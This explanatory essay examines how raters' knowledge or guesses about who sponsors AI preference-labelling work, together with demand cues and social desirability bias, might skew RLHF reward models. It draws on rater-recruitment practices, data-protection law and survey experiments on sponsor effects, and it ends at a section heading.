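# Sponsor and demand effects in preference labels collected by AI developers

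## What are preference labels, and how could knowing the sponsor distort them?

A preference label is a recorded human judgment about something an AI system has written. It usually marks one of two responses as better, but sometimes it scores a single response. Companies that build chatbots buy these labels in bulk to train and test their models. The people who give the labels are called raters, and many of them are paid contractors. The sponsor is the organisation that pays for the labels and will use them, usually an AI developer.

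Survey researchers have long asked whether people answer differently when they know who is paying for a study, when they guess what result the researchers want, or when they hope to look good. The same things could influence a rater who compares two chatbot answers for an AI company. Unlike a distorted survey answer, a distorted label slightly changes the training of a model that many people will use.

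### How one choice enters a model

The training method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to answer questions. It then collects preference labels and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores.

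A user asks a language model whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets, and the model produces two answers. The blunt answer is that an occasional dose is fine for most people, but daily use can raise blood pressure. The cautious answer is that it depends on the tablets and the user's kidneys, so the user should ask a pharmacist first. Both answers are defensible, and a rater has to choose between them.

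Raters often record the choice on a scale. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, gives the example of a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used eight points and allowed no tie. Developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B before they train the reward model, so a slight preference can count as much as a strong one.

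When OpenAI collected preference labels for InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT, one rater's leaning could settle as many as 36 comparisons at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at a time. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so there was usually no second judgment to check the first against.

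In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point. Raters take no part in this step, so any bias the reward model learned from their labels also affects responses they never saw.

Developers have since added other kinds of training. They reward models for mathematical answers that a program can check, and they collect many preference judgments from AI models instead of people. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Some newer methods also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labelled pairs. Human judgment still matters most where no program can check the answer, as with a question about how careful to be with medical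 advice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists safety training, personalisation and evaluation as areas where preference labels remain central.

### From choices to scores

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

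Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 0.4 higher, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60%. A difference of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 10.4 and 10 give the same probability as scores of 0.4 and 0.

The developer has the raters' choices and needs the scores, so training uses the formula in reverse. For each labelled pair, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the rejected one scores higher. It then adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the cautious answer in the ibuprofen pair, the best-fitting difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about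 0.405.

Now suppose that ten of those sixty would have picked the blunt answer, but chose the cautious one because they thought the company would like it. Without that guess, the split would be 50 to 50 and the fitted difference would be zero. No one could tell from the recorded choices that the guess produced the cautious answer's entire advantage.

Real projects rarely have 100 raters compare the same pair of responses. The reward model is instead trained on thousands of different pairs, so it learns features that preferred responses tend to share, such as a line about seeing a pharmacist. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe using the Bradley–Terry model for this purpose as common and successful, but find it unclear why a model first used to match game players should work for responses that raters compare so sparsely.

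Collecting more preference labels reduces some kinds of error but not others. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, treat a label as a record of a judgment made in a particular situation. Independent errors in no particular direction average out as the dataset grows, but a bias that pushes many raters the same way for a long time does not. They focus on raters who work under stress, and they offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, without evidence that the bias exists. But the same reasoning applies to anything that raters on a project have in common, including its sponsor.

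### Why a rater might lean towards caution

The rater comparing the two ibuprofen answers might find them about equally good and still mark the cautious one as better.

A sponsor effect is a change in answers caused by knowing, or believing one knows, who the sponsor is. For example, a rater who believes her labels are for a company with a reputation for careful AI may favor the responses she expects the company to prefer. A rater who wrongly guesses the company behind an anonymous task may do this just as much. The effect can also work against the sponsor. A rater who finds the company preachy might mark down its cautious answers.

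A labeler who doesn't know who is paying may still notice that nearly every prompt in the batch concerns drugs and symptoms, and that each pair sets a careful answer against a breezy one, so the task looks like a test of caution. A demand cue is anything in a task that suggests to participants what result the people running it expect or want, and a demand effect is a change in answers caused by such a cue.

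She may also choose the cautious answer because it looks responsible, without thinking about the company or the test. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, whoever is asking. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), a study of survey answers simulated by AI, identifies the undesirable option as the one that risks social disapproval, for instance by making a person appear selfish or unsympathetic. Choosing an answer that doesn't tell a stranger with high blood pressure to check with a pharmacist might well carry that risk.

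Each of these causes produces the same label, but removing each one would take a different change. Hiding the company's name would remove the sponsor effect but might leave the others. Mixing the medical prompts with recipes and tax questions would remove the demand cue. Social desirability could persist after both changes, and might fade only if the rater felt sure that nobody could trace the choice to her. In real projects the causes also overlap, because a company's name is a demand cue for any rater who infers from it what the company wants.

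The idea of the demand cue goes back to the psychiatrist Martin Orne. He and his colleagues were looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. They gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and told them to keep working until the experimenter returned. The volunteers were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up. These were informal trials with three or four people per group, but Orne built a theory on what they suggested in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962). He argued that volunteers want the study to succeed, so they try to work out its purpose and behave in a way that supports the hypothesis. He called this playing the "good subject", and he called the sum of the cues that convey the hypothesis the experiment's "demand characteristics". The cues could be campus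 rumours, the wording of the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner or the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can tell that the researcher expects a change.

Orne thought that people play the good subject largely without being conscious of it, so a rater could sincerely deny having favoured anyone. He also suspected that when a cue is so obvious that people become fully aware of what the experimenter hopes for, they may try so hard to be honest that they bias their answers the other way. Later laboratory tests of his idea have had mixed results. Paid raters may also care less than his student volunteers about advancing science and more about keeping the work, which could make them more attentive to the sponsor's wishes or just to the written rules.

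Cues can probably influence raters most when they have no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. They found 44 instances in which one person had scored an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 25 of these, they judged that the person had no real preference. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Because the 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, they don't show how common the problem is, and the study did not test sponsor cues. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that raters probably hold stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The concern is with close calls, such as the ibuprofen pair.

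### Following instructions and guessing at wishes

Raters can still take into account what the sponsor wants, because the sponsor is buying judgments made to its own specification. Lambert describes buyers and data vendors agreeing on detailed instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. If raters are instructed to prefer the answer that mentions a pharmacist whenever the user has not named the drug, a rater who does so is doing the job properly.

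Instructions of this kind do change labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers tried to make people's labels fit a particular rule for choosing between short stretches of behaviour in a delivery task. They taught participants the rule explicitly and let them practise with feedback. The participants' labels then fitted the rule better than those of an untrained control group, and the difference was statistically significant.

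McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton (2012) made the same distinction in *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*. They interpreted Orne's early work as being about the preferences that participants perceive behind a study, not its explicit instructions. Their review excluded studies that told people to change their behaviour, because they considered an open request an intervention. They also complained that researchers had stretched the term "demand characteristics" to cover everything from awareness of being watched to errors in self-reports, and recommended that nobody use it without qualification.

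In preference labels, distortion is the part of a label that comes from raters' inferences about what the sponsor wants and that the sponsor would not want in the data. Both conditions are necessary. Raters whose guidelines don't mention doses will still infer that the company dislikes wrong doses and mark them down. The company would welcome that inference, and no guideline could work without many like it. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to use their best judgment alongside the instructions. But the labels are distorted if raters favor hedged answers because they infer that the company likes hedging, when the company wanted to find out which answer people find more useful. The second condition can be hard to apply because a developer may not have decided how much caution it wants. Social desirability bias falls outside the definition because it involves no guess about the sponsor,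 but it can produce the same labels, so a developer has to tell the two apart.

InstructGPT may illustrate the difference between following a sponsor's instructions and guessing what it wants. The model tended to hedge on simple questions. When a user asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it listed the factors that made the outcome hard to predict. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, or admitting uncertainty. Similar hedging could arise if raters favored caution to please a company they saw as careful. But if Ouyang and colleagues are right, the raters did what the guideline asked, so the fix would be to rewrite it, and hiding OpenAI's name would not have helped. Some raters may have read more into the instruction than its writers meant, and only that excess would count as inferred demand.

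Ouyang and colleagues come close to describing a sponsor effect in the same paper. They write that their raters' preferences were influenced by the instructions, by "who they received them from", and by the fact that this was a paid job. They did not measure how much the source of the instructions mattered. They also hired a second group of raters who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. This is decent evidence that the model had not merely fitted the tastes of a few individuals. But the second group came through the same vendors and worked for the same sponsor, so the comparison would not have revealed a leaning that both groups shared.

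## What do raters know about who pays them and why?

A rater can lean towards a sponsor's wishes only if she has some idea, right or wrong, of who the sponsor is or what it wants. How much she can find out depends mainly on how the developer recruits her. She may know who pays for the labels but not which company's model wrote the responses, or that her choices will train an AI but not whose.

### Five ways of collecting labels

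A developer's own employees know the most about who is paying for the labels and why. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers labelled some material themselves during the InstructGPT project, using the same interface as the contractors. Hiding the model names from such raters may not achieve much, because someone who builds a model can often recognise its output.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes contractors whom OpenAI hired directly, paid by the hour and briefed over Slack, a workplace chat service. They would almost certainly have known that they were working for OpenAI.

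Raters hired through a data vendor may have little contact with the developer. *GIM* (2026), a test of AI models on tasks that combine several cognitive skills, included a study with human participants. The vendor Labelbox recruited them, checked their credentials, paid them, obtained their consent and managed all direct contact. The research team set the recruitment criteria and approved each person's profile before any work began, so it knew a fair amount about the participants. They completed test tasks rather than comparing responses, but a developer can buy preference labels in the same way. Vendors also often run projects under code names, so raters see the vendor's name and a project title but have to guess the client and the purpose.

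Crowdworkers may know little about a task beyond its description. For *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), twenty people on the marketplace Prolific each read 50 conversations and picked the best and worst of four possible responses. The task description included the line "Your judgment will help improve AI systems", but named neither a sponsor nor the model that wrote the responses. The stated purpose was also vaguer than the real one, which was to check that an AI judge's preference for certain responses matched what people would choose.

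Chatbot users are sometimes shown two responses side by side and asked to pick one. They know whose product they are using and will normally assume that the same company made both responses, but they are less likely to know what happens to their choice. Lambert shows an example from ChatGPT with two test versions of the model, and notes that some applications use such choices for training while others use them only to evaluate models. OpenAI was more explicit about prompts in the InstructGPT period, when it repeatedly notified users of its test interface that it could train later models on what they typed.

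Voters on public comparison sites know which site they are using but not which models they are comparing. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, compares answers from two unnamed models and votes, and only then sees the names. The votes feed a public ranking in which developers have a stake, but a voter who can't tell the models apart has no easy way to favour one of them.

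| Arrangement | Does the rater know the sponsor? | The maker of the responses? | The purpose? | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employees | Yes | Often easy to guess | Yes | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022: OpenAI's researchers labelled some material |
| Contractors through a vendor | Often not by name | Usually not | In outline | *GIM*, 2026: the vendor handled all direct contact (an evaluation study, not preference labels) |
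| Crowdworkers | Depends on the task description | Usually not | Depends on the wording | Hahm and colleagues, 2026: the task text gave a purpose and no sponsor |
| Users inside a product | Yes, the product's owner | The company, but not the version | Often unclear | Lambert: two ChatGPT responses side by side |
| Voters on a comparison site | They know the site | Not until they have voted | A public ranking | Lambert: Arena |

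Apart from the documented cases, these entries are inferences from how each arrangement works. Few papers record what anyone actually told the raters.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2022

The two fullest accounts of recruitment are now more than four years old. OpenAI tested applicants before hiring them to label data for InstructGPT. Its researchers labelled a set of prompts and responses, then measured how often each applicant agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and how to rank responses. They also scored applicants' own answers to delicate prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups each applicant felt able to judge. Ouyang and colleagues say they made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

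Ouyang and colleagues trained the raters they hired, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team small partly to make this contact easier. All 19 raters who later filled in a satisfaction survey said they were glad they had done the work, and some praised how much the researchers communicated with them. Good relations probably improve labels, but they also give raters a reason to please the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, because they wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases, they were training the model on their own preferences as well as the raters'.

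Anthropic screened its raters differently. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the company recruited US workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and freelancers on Upwork. About 20 MTurk workers had produced some 80% of the early data. The researchers judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, because they expected people who wrote well to judge well too, and did not filter anyone by agreement. Raters mostly applied their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful, although Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful".

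Anthropic's researchers were in daily contact over Slack with a selected group of around 30 workers, announcing tasks, giving guidance and discussing hard cases. A second group of MTurk workers, who mostly tried to provoke harmful responses, received work less regularly, and the paper mentions no daily contact with them. So raters on the same project, using similar screens, may have known quite different amounts about the sponsor.

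Neither paper states outright that the raters knew the company's name. For anyone in the chat channels it's a safe guess.

### What developers disclose now

Developers have since published much less about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' own documents, sets out the InstructGPT details at some length but reports no further information for GPT-4 and later work. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2024) scored 14 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators and found that most or all of them remained opaque about data labour, among other areas.

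*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rewrote most of the indicators and scored 13 companies. Twelve indicators concern how a company acquires its data, including the main sources of new human-made data, the instructions the company gives the people who produce it, and those people's pay, location and protections. The average score on these twelve was 31%. IBM received all twelve points, Google and Meta four each, Anthropic three, OpenAI one and xAI none. The scores also cover matters such as web crawling and licensed data, so they don't show exactly what each company disclosed about its raters, although a company with only one point can't have disclosed much.

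The number of companies submitting reports to the index has also fallen, from fourteen for the 2024 edition to seven for the 2025 edition. The average overall score dropped from 58 to about 41 out of 100, partly because of stricter and newer questions.

None of the 2025 indicators covers what raters know about the sponsor, so a developer could earn full marks whether or not its raters knew whom they were working for. Outsiders therefore lack the first fact they need to judge how much sponsor effects might influence a particular model. Open releases don't supply it either. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

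### Clues that remain when nobody names the sponsor

A developer that removes its name from a project can still reveal much of what it wants, most obviously through its guidelines. When OpenAI asked InstructGPT raters to judge toxic text, the instructions opened by explaining that "we" wanted to evaluate how good "our AI models" were at producing text that wasn't toxic. Even without a company name, raters can infer that the models belong to whoever set the task and that success means text that isn't toxic. Hahm and colleagues told their raters that a response refusing a harmful request is generally better than one that complies. A rater may apply this rule to requests it wasn't meant for, and mark down the blunt ibuprofen answer.

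The interface can carry the same message. Before ranking the responses, OpenAI's raters had to answer yes-or-no questions about each one on screen, including whether it gave harmful advice and whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant. A rater who has just checked for harmful advice may well rank with that in mind.

Speed can reveal which model wrote a response. Anthropic sometimes used a slower system that generated several responses and showed only the highest-scoring one, and raters told the company about the delay. When Anthropic compared this system with a faster one, it showed neither response until both were complete, to reduce bias. The company had evidently considered what raters could infer, at least about the models.

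Raters can infer little from confidentiality terms except that the client has something to protect. They may also try to guess who the client is from a code name and a run of similar prompts, but they can guess wrong. Lambert writes that some data companies have advertised customers they never worked with, so a rater who looks up her vendor's client list may settle on the wrong developer. Someone who labels for Scale AI might also assume, perhaps wrongly, that the labels go to Meta, which bought a stake in Scale in 2025.

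Over time, raters probably learn the most about what a client wants from reviewers' feedback. Lambert describes a typical contract in which the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early data than of the later data. If the buyer complains about a batch, raters are likely to receive the complaint as a correction. A rater whose reviewer has twice overruled her for choosing the breezier answer knows that the client dislikes breezy answers, even if she doesn't know who the client is.

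The sentence in the Prolific task about helping to improve AI systems is a purpose cue, because raters learn from it that their choices will have consequences beyond the task. Experiments on people who know they are training an AI provide evidence on whether this knowledge changes what they choose.

### Why screening by agreement rewards guessing

Developers have checked raters against their own labels since the early days of the method. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that Scale AI sometimes compared its raters' work with a small number of labels from the researchers. For *WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions with a web browser, the researchers did about 100 comparisons themselves, gave the same ones to every rater and monitored how often the raters agreed with the researchers.

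Measuring agreement with researchers is useful because low agreement can identify raters who click at random or have misunderstood the task. When one response contains a plain error, agreeing with a careful researcher is nearly the same as being right. Agreement is a less reliable sign of being right when the responses are close in quality.

Suppose an applicant labels 100 test pairs and must match the developer's labels on at least 75 to get the job. In 40 pairs, one response is clearly better and everyone picks it. The other 60 are like the ibuprofen pair, and the developer's researchers chose the cautious answer in 48 of them. The applicant follows her own taste and picks the cautious answer half the time, independently of the researchers' choices. She can expect to agree on 40 + 30 = 70 pairs and has about a one-in-eight chance of passing. A second applicant with the same taste notices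 that the company seems to like caution and picks the cautious answer every time. He agrees on 40 + 48 = 88 pairs and gets the job.

The hiring test also admits people who sincerely prefer caution, and their scores look the same as those of a rater who guesses which answer the developer wants. Once hired, that rater has good reason to keep guessing. If the developer mixes its own labelled pairs into the ordinary work without marking them, any pair might be a check, so the safe policy is to guess the developer's answer on every pair.

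If a developer has selected raters who are good at hiding which answer they find more useful, their labels can help it copy its researchers' judgment at scale but are a poor guide to which answer people find more useful.

The published agreement rates don't show how much raters guess at what researchers want. WebGPT's raters matched the researchers 74% of the time, while Anthropic's raters, who hadn't been screened for agreement, matched its researchers about 63% of the time. Screening or monitoring could have raised agreement by encouraging guessing, but screening could also have raised it by removing careless raters, and the tasks were different. InstructGPT provides a little evidence against the guessing explanation. Raters who had passed its screening test agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with about 77% for a second group who hadn't taken the test. Screening evidently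 did not produce an unusually uniform group, although these figures compare raters with each other and not with the researchers. An experiment could separate the explanations by screening one group on close calls and another only on clear ones.

### What raters must be told

European data-protection law comes closest to requiring that the sponsor be named. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. This includes a rater's name and payment details, and probably her labels if someone can link them to her. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice treated an examiner's comments on an exam script as personal data about the candidate, and accepted that they also relate to the examiner, whose position is much like a rater's.

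Article 13 of the regulation requires the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process the data, to give its identity, contact details and purposes when it collects data from someone. The controller must also disclose who will receive the data, but it may name just a category, such as "AI developers". Whether raters have a right to know the developer's name at the outset therefore depends on whether the developer is a controller or just a recipient.

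The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on controllers and processors (2021) treat a company that commissions market research and specifies what it wants to know as a controller, even though it receives only statistics and never sees the personal data. A developer that writes the guidelines for raters and sets the recruitment criteria seems to be in a similar position. It could reply that the company wanted to learn about people, whereas it wants to learn about chatbot responses, not about the raters. That argument is weaker if the developer also tracks each rater's agreement rate.

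If the developer is a controller, postponing its name is hard to reconcile with Article 13, which requires controllers to identify themselves when they collect the data. Article 14, which applies when a controller obtains data from somewhere other than the person concerned, generally allows up to a month and makes an exception where giving the information would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. A developer might invoke Article 14 for data that an independent vendor passes on, but less plausibly when the vendor collects the data on the developer's behalf. Raters can also ask afterwards who received their data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that people who request access to their data are normally entitled to know the actual recipients.

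Research ethics rules emphasise disclosure of a study's purpose more than its funding. The main US regulation, the Common Rule, requires researchers to explain a study's purposes, procedures and foreseeable risks, but its list of basic consent information does not include the funder's name. An ethics board can let researchers omit some of this information if the study is low-risk and would otherwise be impracticable, but they must supply it afterwards where appropriate. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, requires researchers to disclose their sources of funding. Routine commercial labelling usually falls outside both, because the Common Rule covers federally supported work that aims at generalisable knowledge and the Declaration covers medical research.

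Survey-industry codes leave more room to delay disclosure. The 2016 code of the International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a research trade body, requires researchers to identify themselves promptly but lets them withhold the general purpose of the research until the method allows them to state it. The American Association for Public Opinion Research requires its members to tell readers who sponsored a study when they publish results, but this does not oblige an interviewer to name the sponsor before the first question. Both codes bind those who sign up to them, and a company that sells preference labels may not consider its work survey research.

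A vendor could therefore identify itself at the start, promise to name the client at the end and let raters withdraw their labels once they know. In the EU, this would be safest where the developer is not a data controller. The approach suits a single session better than a six-week contract, because a rater who learns the client's name after the first batch will know it while labeling the rest.

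## Does naming the sponsor change survey answers?

Withholding the client's name until the labeling is done is worthwhile only if the name would change the labels. Survey researchers have tested a similar question by randomly assigning people to receive the same questionnaire under different sponsors' names. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the name.

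Naming the sponsor can affect who agrees to take part, how carefully they respond, and the answers they give. Strictly speaking, only a change in the answers is a sponsor effect, but a change in who takes part can alter a dataset just as much.

### Guns, crime and three invented sponsors

Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues (2009), in *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error*, measured all three outcomes in one experiment. In early 2007, 3,000 members of two commercial web panels completed a survey that named the University of Michigan as its sponsor and included questions on gun control. About a month later, the researchers invited the same people to a second survey without mentioning that the two were connected. They randomly assigned each person one of three invented sponsors: the National Coalition of Gun Owners, the National Coalition for Victims of Gun Violence,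 or the more neutral National Center for the Study of Crime. They also varied the stated topic and the expected length.

The researchers found little evidence that the sponsor affected how many people took part or what sort of people they were, but some answers changed. People whose second survey came from the gun owners became less favourable to gun control than they had been in the first, compared with people whose second survey came from the other two sponsors. The researchers had each person's earlier answers, so they could tell a change of answer from a change in who was answering.

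The evidence that the sponsor affects how carefully people answer is weaker. People who thought well of the sponsor were less likely to give the same answer to every question in a grid, a common sign of careless answering. But the researchers randomised the sponsor, not people's opinion of it, and people who think well of organisations in general may also be more conscientious about surveys.

The finding on participation might understate how often a sponsor's name puts people off. Only 4.1% of the people invited from one panel and 14.8% from the other had completed the first survey, so the second invitation went to people who were unusually willing to answer questions.

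### How a name can change the data when nobody changes an answer

Suppose a developer known for cautious AI recruits raters from 1,000 people, half of whom would pick the cautious ibuprofen answer and half the blunt one. If the advertisement names only the data vendor, 40% of each group accept, which gives 200 raters of each kind. If it names the developer, some people who find the company preachy decline and more admirers accept, so the raters include 240 who would pick the cautious answer and 160 who would pick the blunt one. This is the same 60 to 40 split as when ten raters in 100 guessed at the company's wishes, but here every rater has given her honest opinion.

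Removing the developer's name from the labelling screen would not correct this, because the selection took place when people read the advertisement.

Groves, Presser and colleagues (2012), in *Support for the Survey Sponsor and Nonresponse Bias*, mailed a survey to people whose level of support for the March of Dimes they already knew. The survey named as its sponsor either the March of Dimes, an American charity for mothers and babies, or the University of Michigan. Supporters were more likely to reply under either name, which biased the results on questions linked to support. The bias was greater under the charity's name.

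Support for the charity raised participation to the same extent in both versions, which makes the greater bias look odd. The likely explanation is that more people replied to the university overall. Survey statisticians use this approximation for the bias in an average:

bias ≈ Cov(p, y) / p̄

Here p is a person's chance of replying, p̄ is the average of p, y is the person's answer, and Cov(p, y) measures how much p and y rise together. Suppose half the people on a mailing list are supporters. If 50% of the supporters and 30% of the others reply to the university, supporters make up 62.5% of the replies. If 40% and 20% reply to the charity, the gap is still 20 points, but supporters make up two thirds of the replies. A name that deters everyone by the same number of points can therefore increase the bias. A developer that many people would rather not work for could have this problem even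 if its name deterred critics and admirers equally.

A survey's stated topic can also affect who responds. Tourangeau and colleagues describe a mail experiment whose recipients included contributors to the World Wildlife Fund. Contributors who replied were much more likely to report having watched birds in the past year when the stated topic was birds and bird-watching than when it was the design of indoor shopping malls. Bird-watchers had probably chosen to answer the bird survey, although the large picture of a bird on its cover may also have helped some people remember watching birds.

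Enclosing $2 with the questionnaire weakened the link between the topic and the answers. Payment attracts people who don't much care about the subject, and it may also attract people who don't much care about the sponsor. Selection may therefore be weaker among paid raters than among volunteers.

A sponsor's name may also affect who drops out. Klofstad, Boulianne and Basson (2010), in *Sponsor Prominence and Responses Patterns to an Online Survey*, studied a campus transport survey at the University of Wisconsin–Madison that was sent by either the transport department or the campus survey centre. The sponsor's prominence had no significant effect on how many people responded, but it did affect how many gave up partway. More data is lost when a rater quits, since one who leaves in the second week of a contract would have produced several more weeks of labels. Where a handful of workers produce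 most of the labels, as they did for Anthropic's early data, a few decisions to join or leave could change the balance of opinion in the data.

### Do people take more care for some sponsors?

Leeper and Thorson (2019), in *Should We Worry About Sponsorship-Induced Bias in Online Political Science Surveys?*, compared the effects of naming a university or a marketing firm as the sponsor of an online survey. They looked for satisficing (giving answers just good enough to get through the questionnaire), demand effects, and socially desirable answers. They found no evidence that the sponsor affected response quality, and people's previous experience of online surveys made no difference to quality either.

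This is reassuring about ordinary academic surveys, but neither sponsor had an obvious position on the questions. A respondent who wanted to please a marketing firm would have struggled to guess which political opinions it preferred.

Researchers in Mexico tested a wider range of sponsors. They invited 8,500 members of an online panel, all aged 40 to 50 and from big cities, and randomly assigned one of eight headers to each participant's questionnaire. Two headers had university logos, one Mexican and one foreign, and two had the logos of Mexico's environment and health ministries. Three had versions of an invented development bank's logo in different colours and languages, and the last was blank. Participants saw the header only after they had started, so it could affect whether they finished but not whether they joined. Of the 4,175 people who started, 3,616 finished.

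No sponsor did best on every measure of care. More people finished the survey under the Mexican university's logo than under the environment ministry's or with the blank header. But people who finished under the university's logo tended to leave more questions unanswered than those who saw no logo, although the evidence was weak. The total time people took did not differ significantly between any of the sponsors. A researcher who looked only at completion rates would have concluded that the university's name made people more diligent.

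### When the name changes what people answer

Naming a political party as the sponsor of an election survey should be a strong test of sponsor effects, because the party has a clear interest in the answers. Tourangeau, Presser and Sun (2014), in *The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys*, ran three experiments that varied whether the survey identified a partisan sponsor, and one of them also varied which sponsor it identified. They expected dramatic effects and found only minor ones in all three.

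In their conference poster *Who's Paying for This?*, Rodriguez and Ditto (2018) reported a similar result. They placed randomly chosen banners showing political figures or values above questions about political attitudes. Most comparisons showed no significant difference. People who saw cues about Clinton appeared to give less sexist answers, but a single difference among many comparisons could easily be due to chance.

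The Mexican experiment produced a larger effect. The researchers asked people how much they would pay each year for ten years for a product that slightly reduced their own risk of dying, by 5 or 10 in 10,000. The environment ministry's logo lowered the average amount by 22% to 25% compared with the other sponsors, and the health ministry's lowered it by 13% to 17%.

The result for the environment ministry remained when the researchers controlled for income, health and other characteristics. The health ministry result was less certain because in most analyses it met only a lenient threshold for statistical significance. Most other comparisons between sponsors showed no difference. Eight headers make 28 possible pairs, so a few apparent differences would be unsurprising even if the logos had no effect.

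If respondents thought a ministry would like to hear that the public would pay for safety, they were evidently not trying to please it. The researchers suggest that some respondents understated what they would pay because they suspected that the government might later charge them, or felt that it should pay part of the cost. Stated trust in the ministries did not explain the effect. People may also have inflated their answers to the universities and the bank because they thought those answers would have no consequences. The experiment can't show which sponsor received the more accurate answers. Similarly, people who provide preference labels may give strategic answers as well as polite ones to a sponsor with power over what happens next.

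A sponsor's name can also change answers by suggesting what a question means. Tourangeau and colleagues describe an experiment by Norenzayan and Schwarz in which students read about mass murders and explained the killers' motives. Students whose questionnaire came on the letterhead of an "Institute of Personality Research" wrote more about the killers' character, while those whose questionnaire came from an "Institute of Social Research" wrote more about the killers' circumstances. Neither institute had an evident stake in the answer. The students seem to have given the kind of explanation they thought the researchers could use, as people do in conversation.

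Galesic and Tourangeau observed something similar in a web survey about incidents at work. They presented the questions to some people as a "Sexual Harassment Survey" from a group called Women Against Sexual Harassment, and to others as a "Work Atmosphere Study" from the Work Environment Institute. People in the first group reported fewer incidents unrelated to harassment and more that clearly involved it. They also rated every situation as more likely to be harassment, even a colleague's failure to share important information. The title changed along with the sponsor, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the sponsor's name alone.

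Raters face a similar ambiguity whenever a guideline tells them to choose the "better" or "more helpful" response. A rater who believes she works for a company that stresses safety may take "better" to mean "safer" and choose the cautious ibuprofen answer without trying to flatter anyone. Her label is still distorted if the company meant "more useful to the person asking".

### A researcher's name in place of an organisation's

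People's answers in face-to-face and telephone interviews have long varied with the interviewer's race and gender. In *Investigator Characteristics and Respondent Behavior in Online Surveys*, White, Strezhnev and colleagues (2018) tested whether a name on a screen has a similar effect. They recruited about 5,000 MTurk workers through a one-question survey, aiming for 2,000 respondents to the main survey. They randomly assigned each worker to one of eight invented researchers, such as Ebony Gaines or Brett Walsh, whose names suggested a black or white man or woman. Each worker could see only that researcher's advertisement for the main survey, and the consent form showed the same name.

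The names made little difference to who took part, and more than 97% of those who started the survey finished it. Names that suggested a black researcher had no significant effect on answers about racial resentment, voting for a black president or social spending. Under a woman's name, people were about 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to express support for women, but the difference was not significant after correction for testing several outcomes. The researchers calculated that they would probably have detected any effect larger than 5 points.

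An effect of 5 percentage points may be negligible to a pollster but still matter to a developer. If 5 raters in 100 move towards caution on a pair that would otherwise split evenly, the result is 55 to 45, and the fitted difference in scores is about 0.20. That shift would be trivial in one close pair, but across thousands of pairs it would train the reward model to favour caution. Survey experiments that find "no effect" have usually ruled out only effects large enough to matter in a survey.

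White and colleagues offer two explanations for why the names had so little effect. Reading a name may affect people much less than talking to someone, or MTurk workers may hurry past the consent form without noticing the name. Their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

### From one questionnaire to months of labelling

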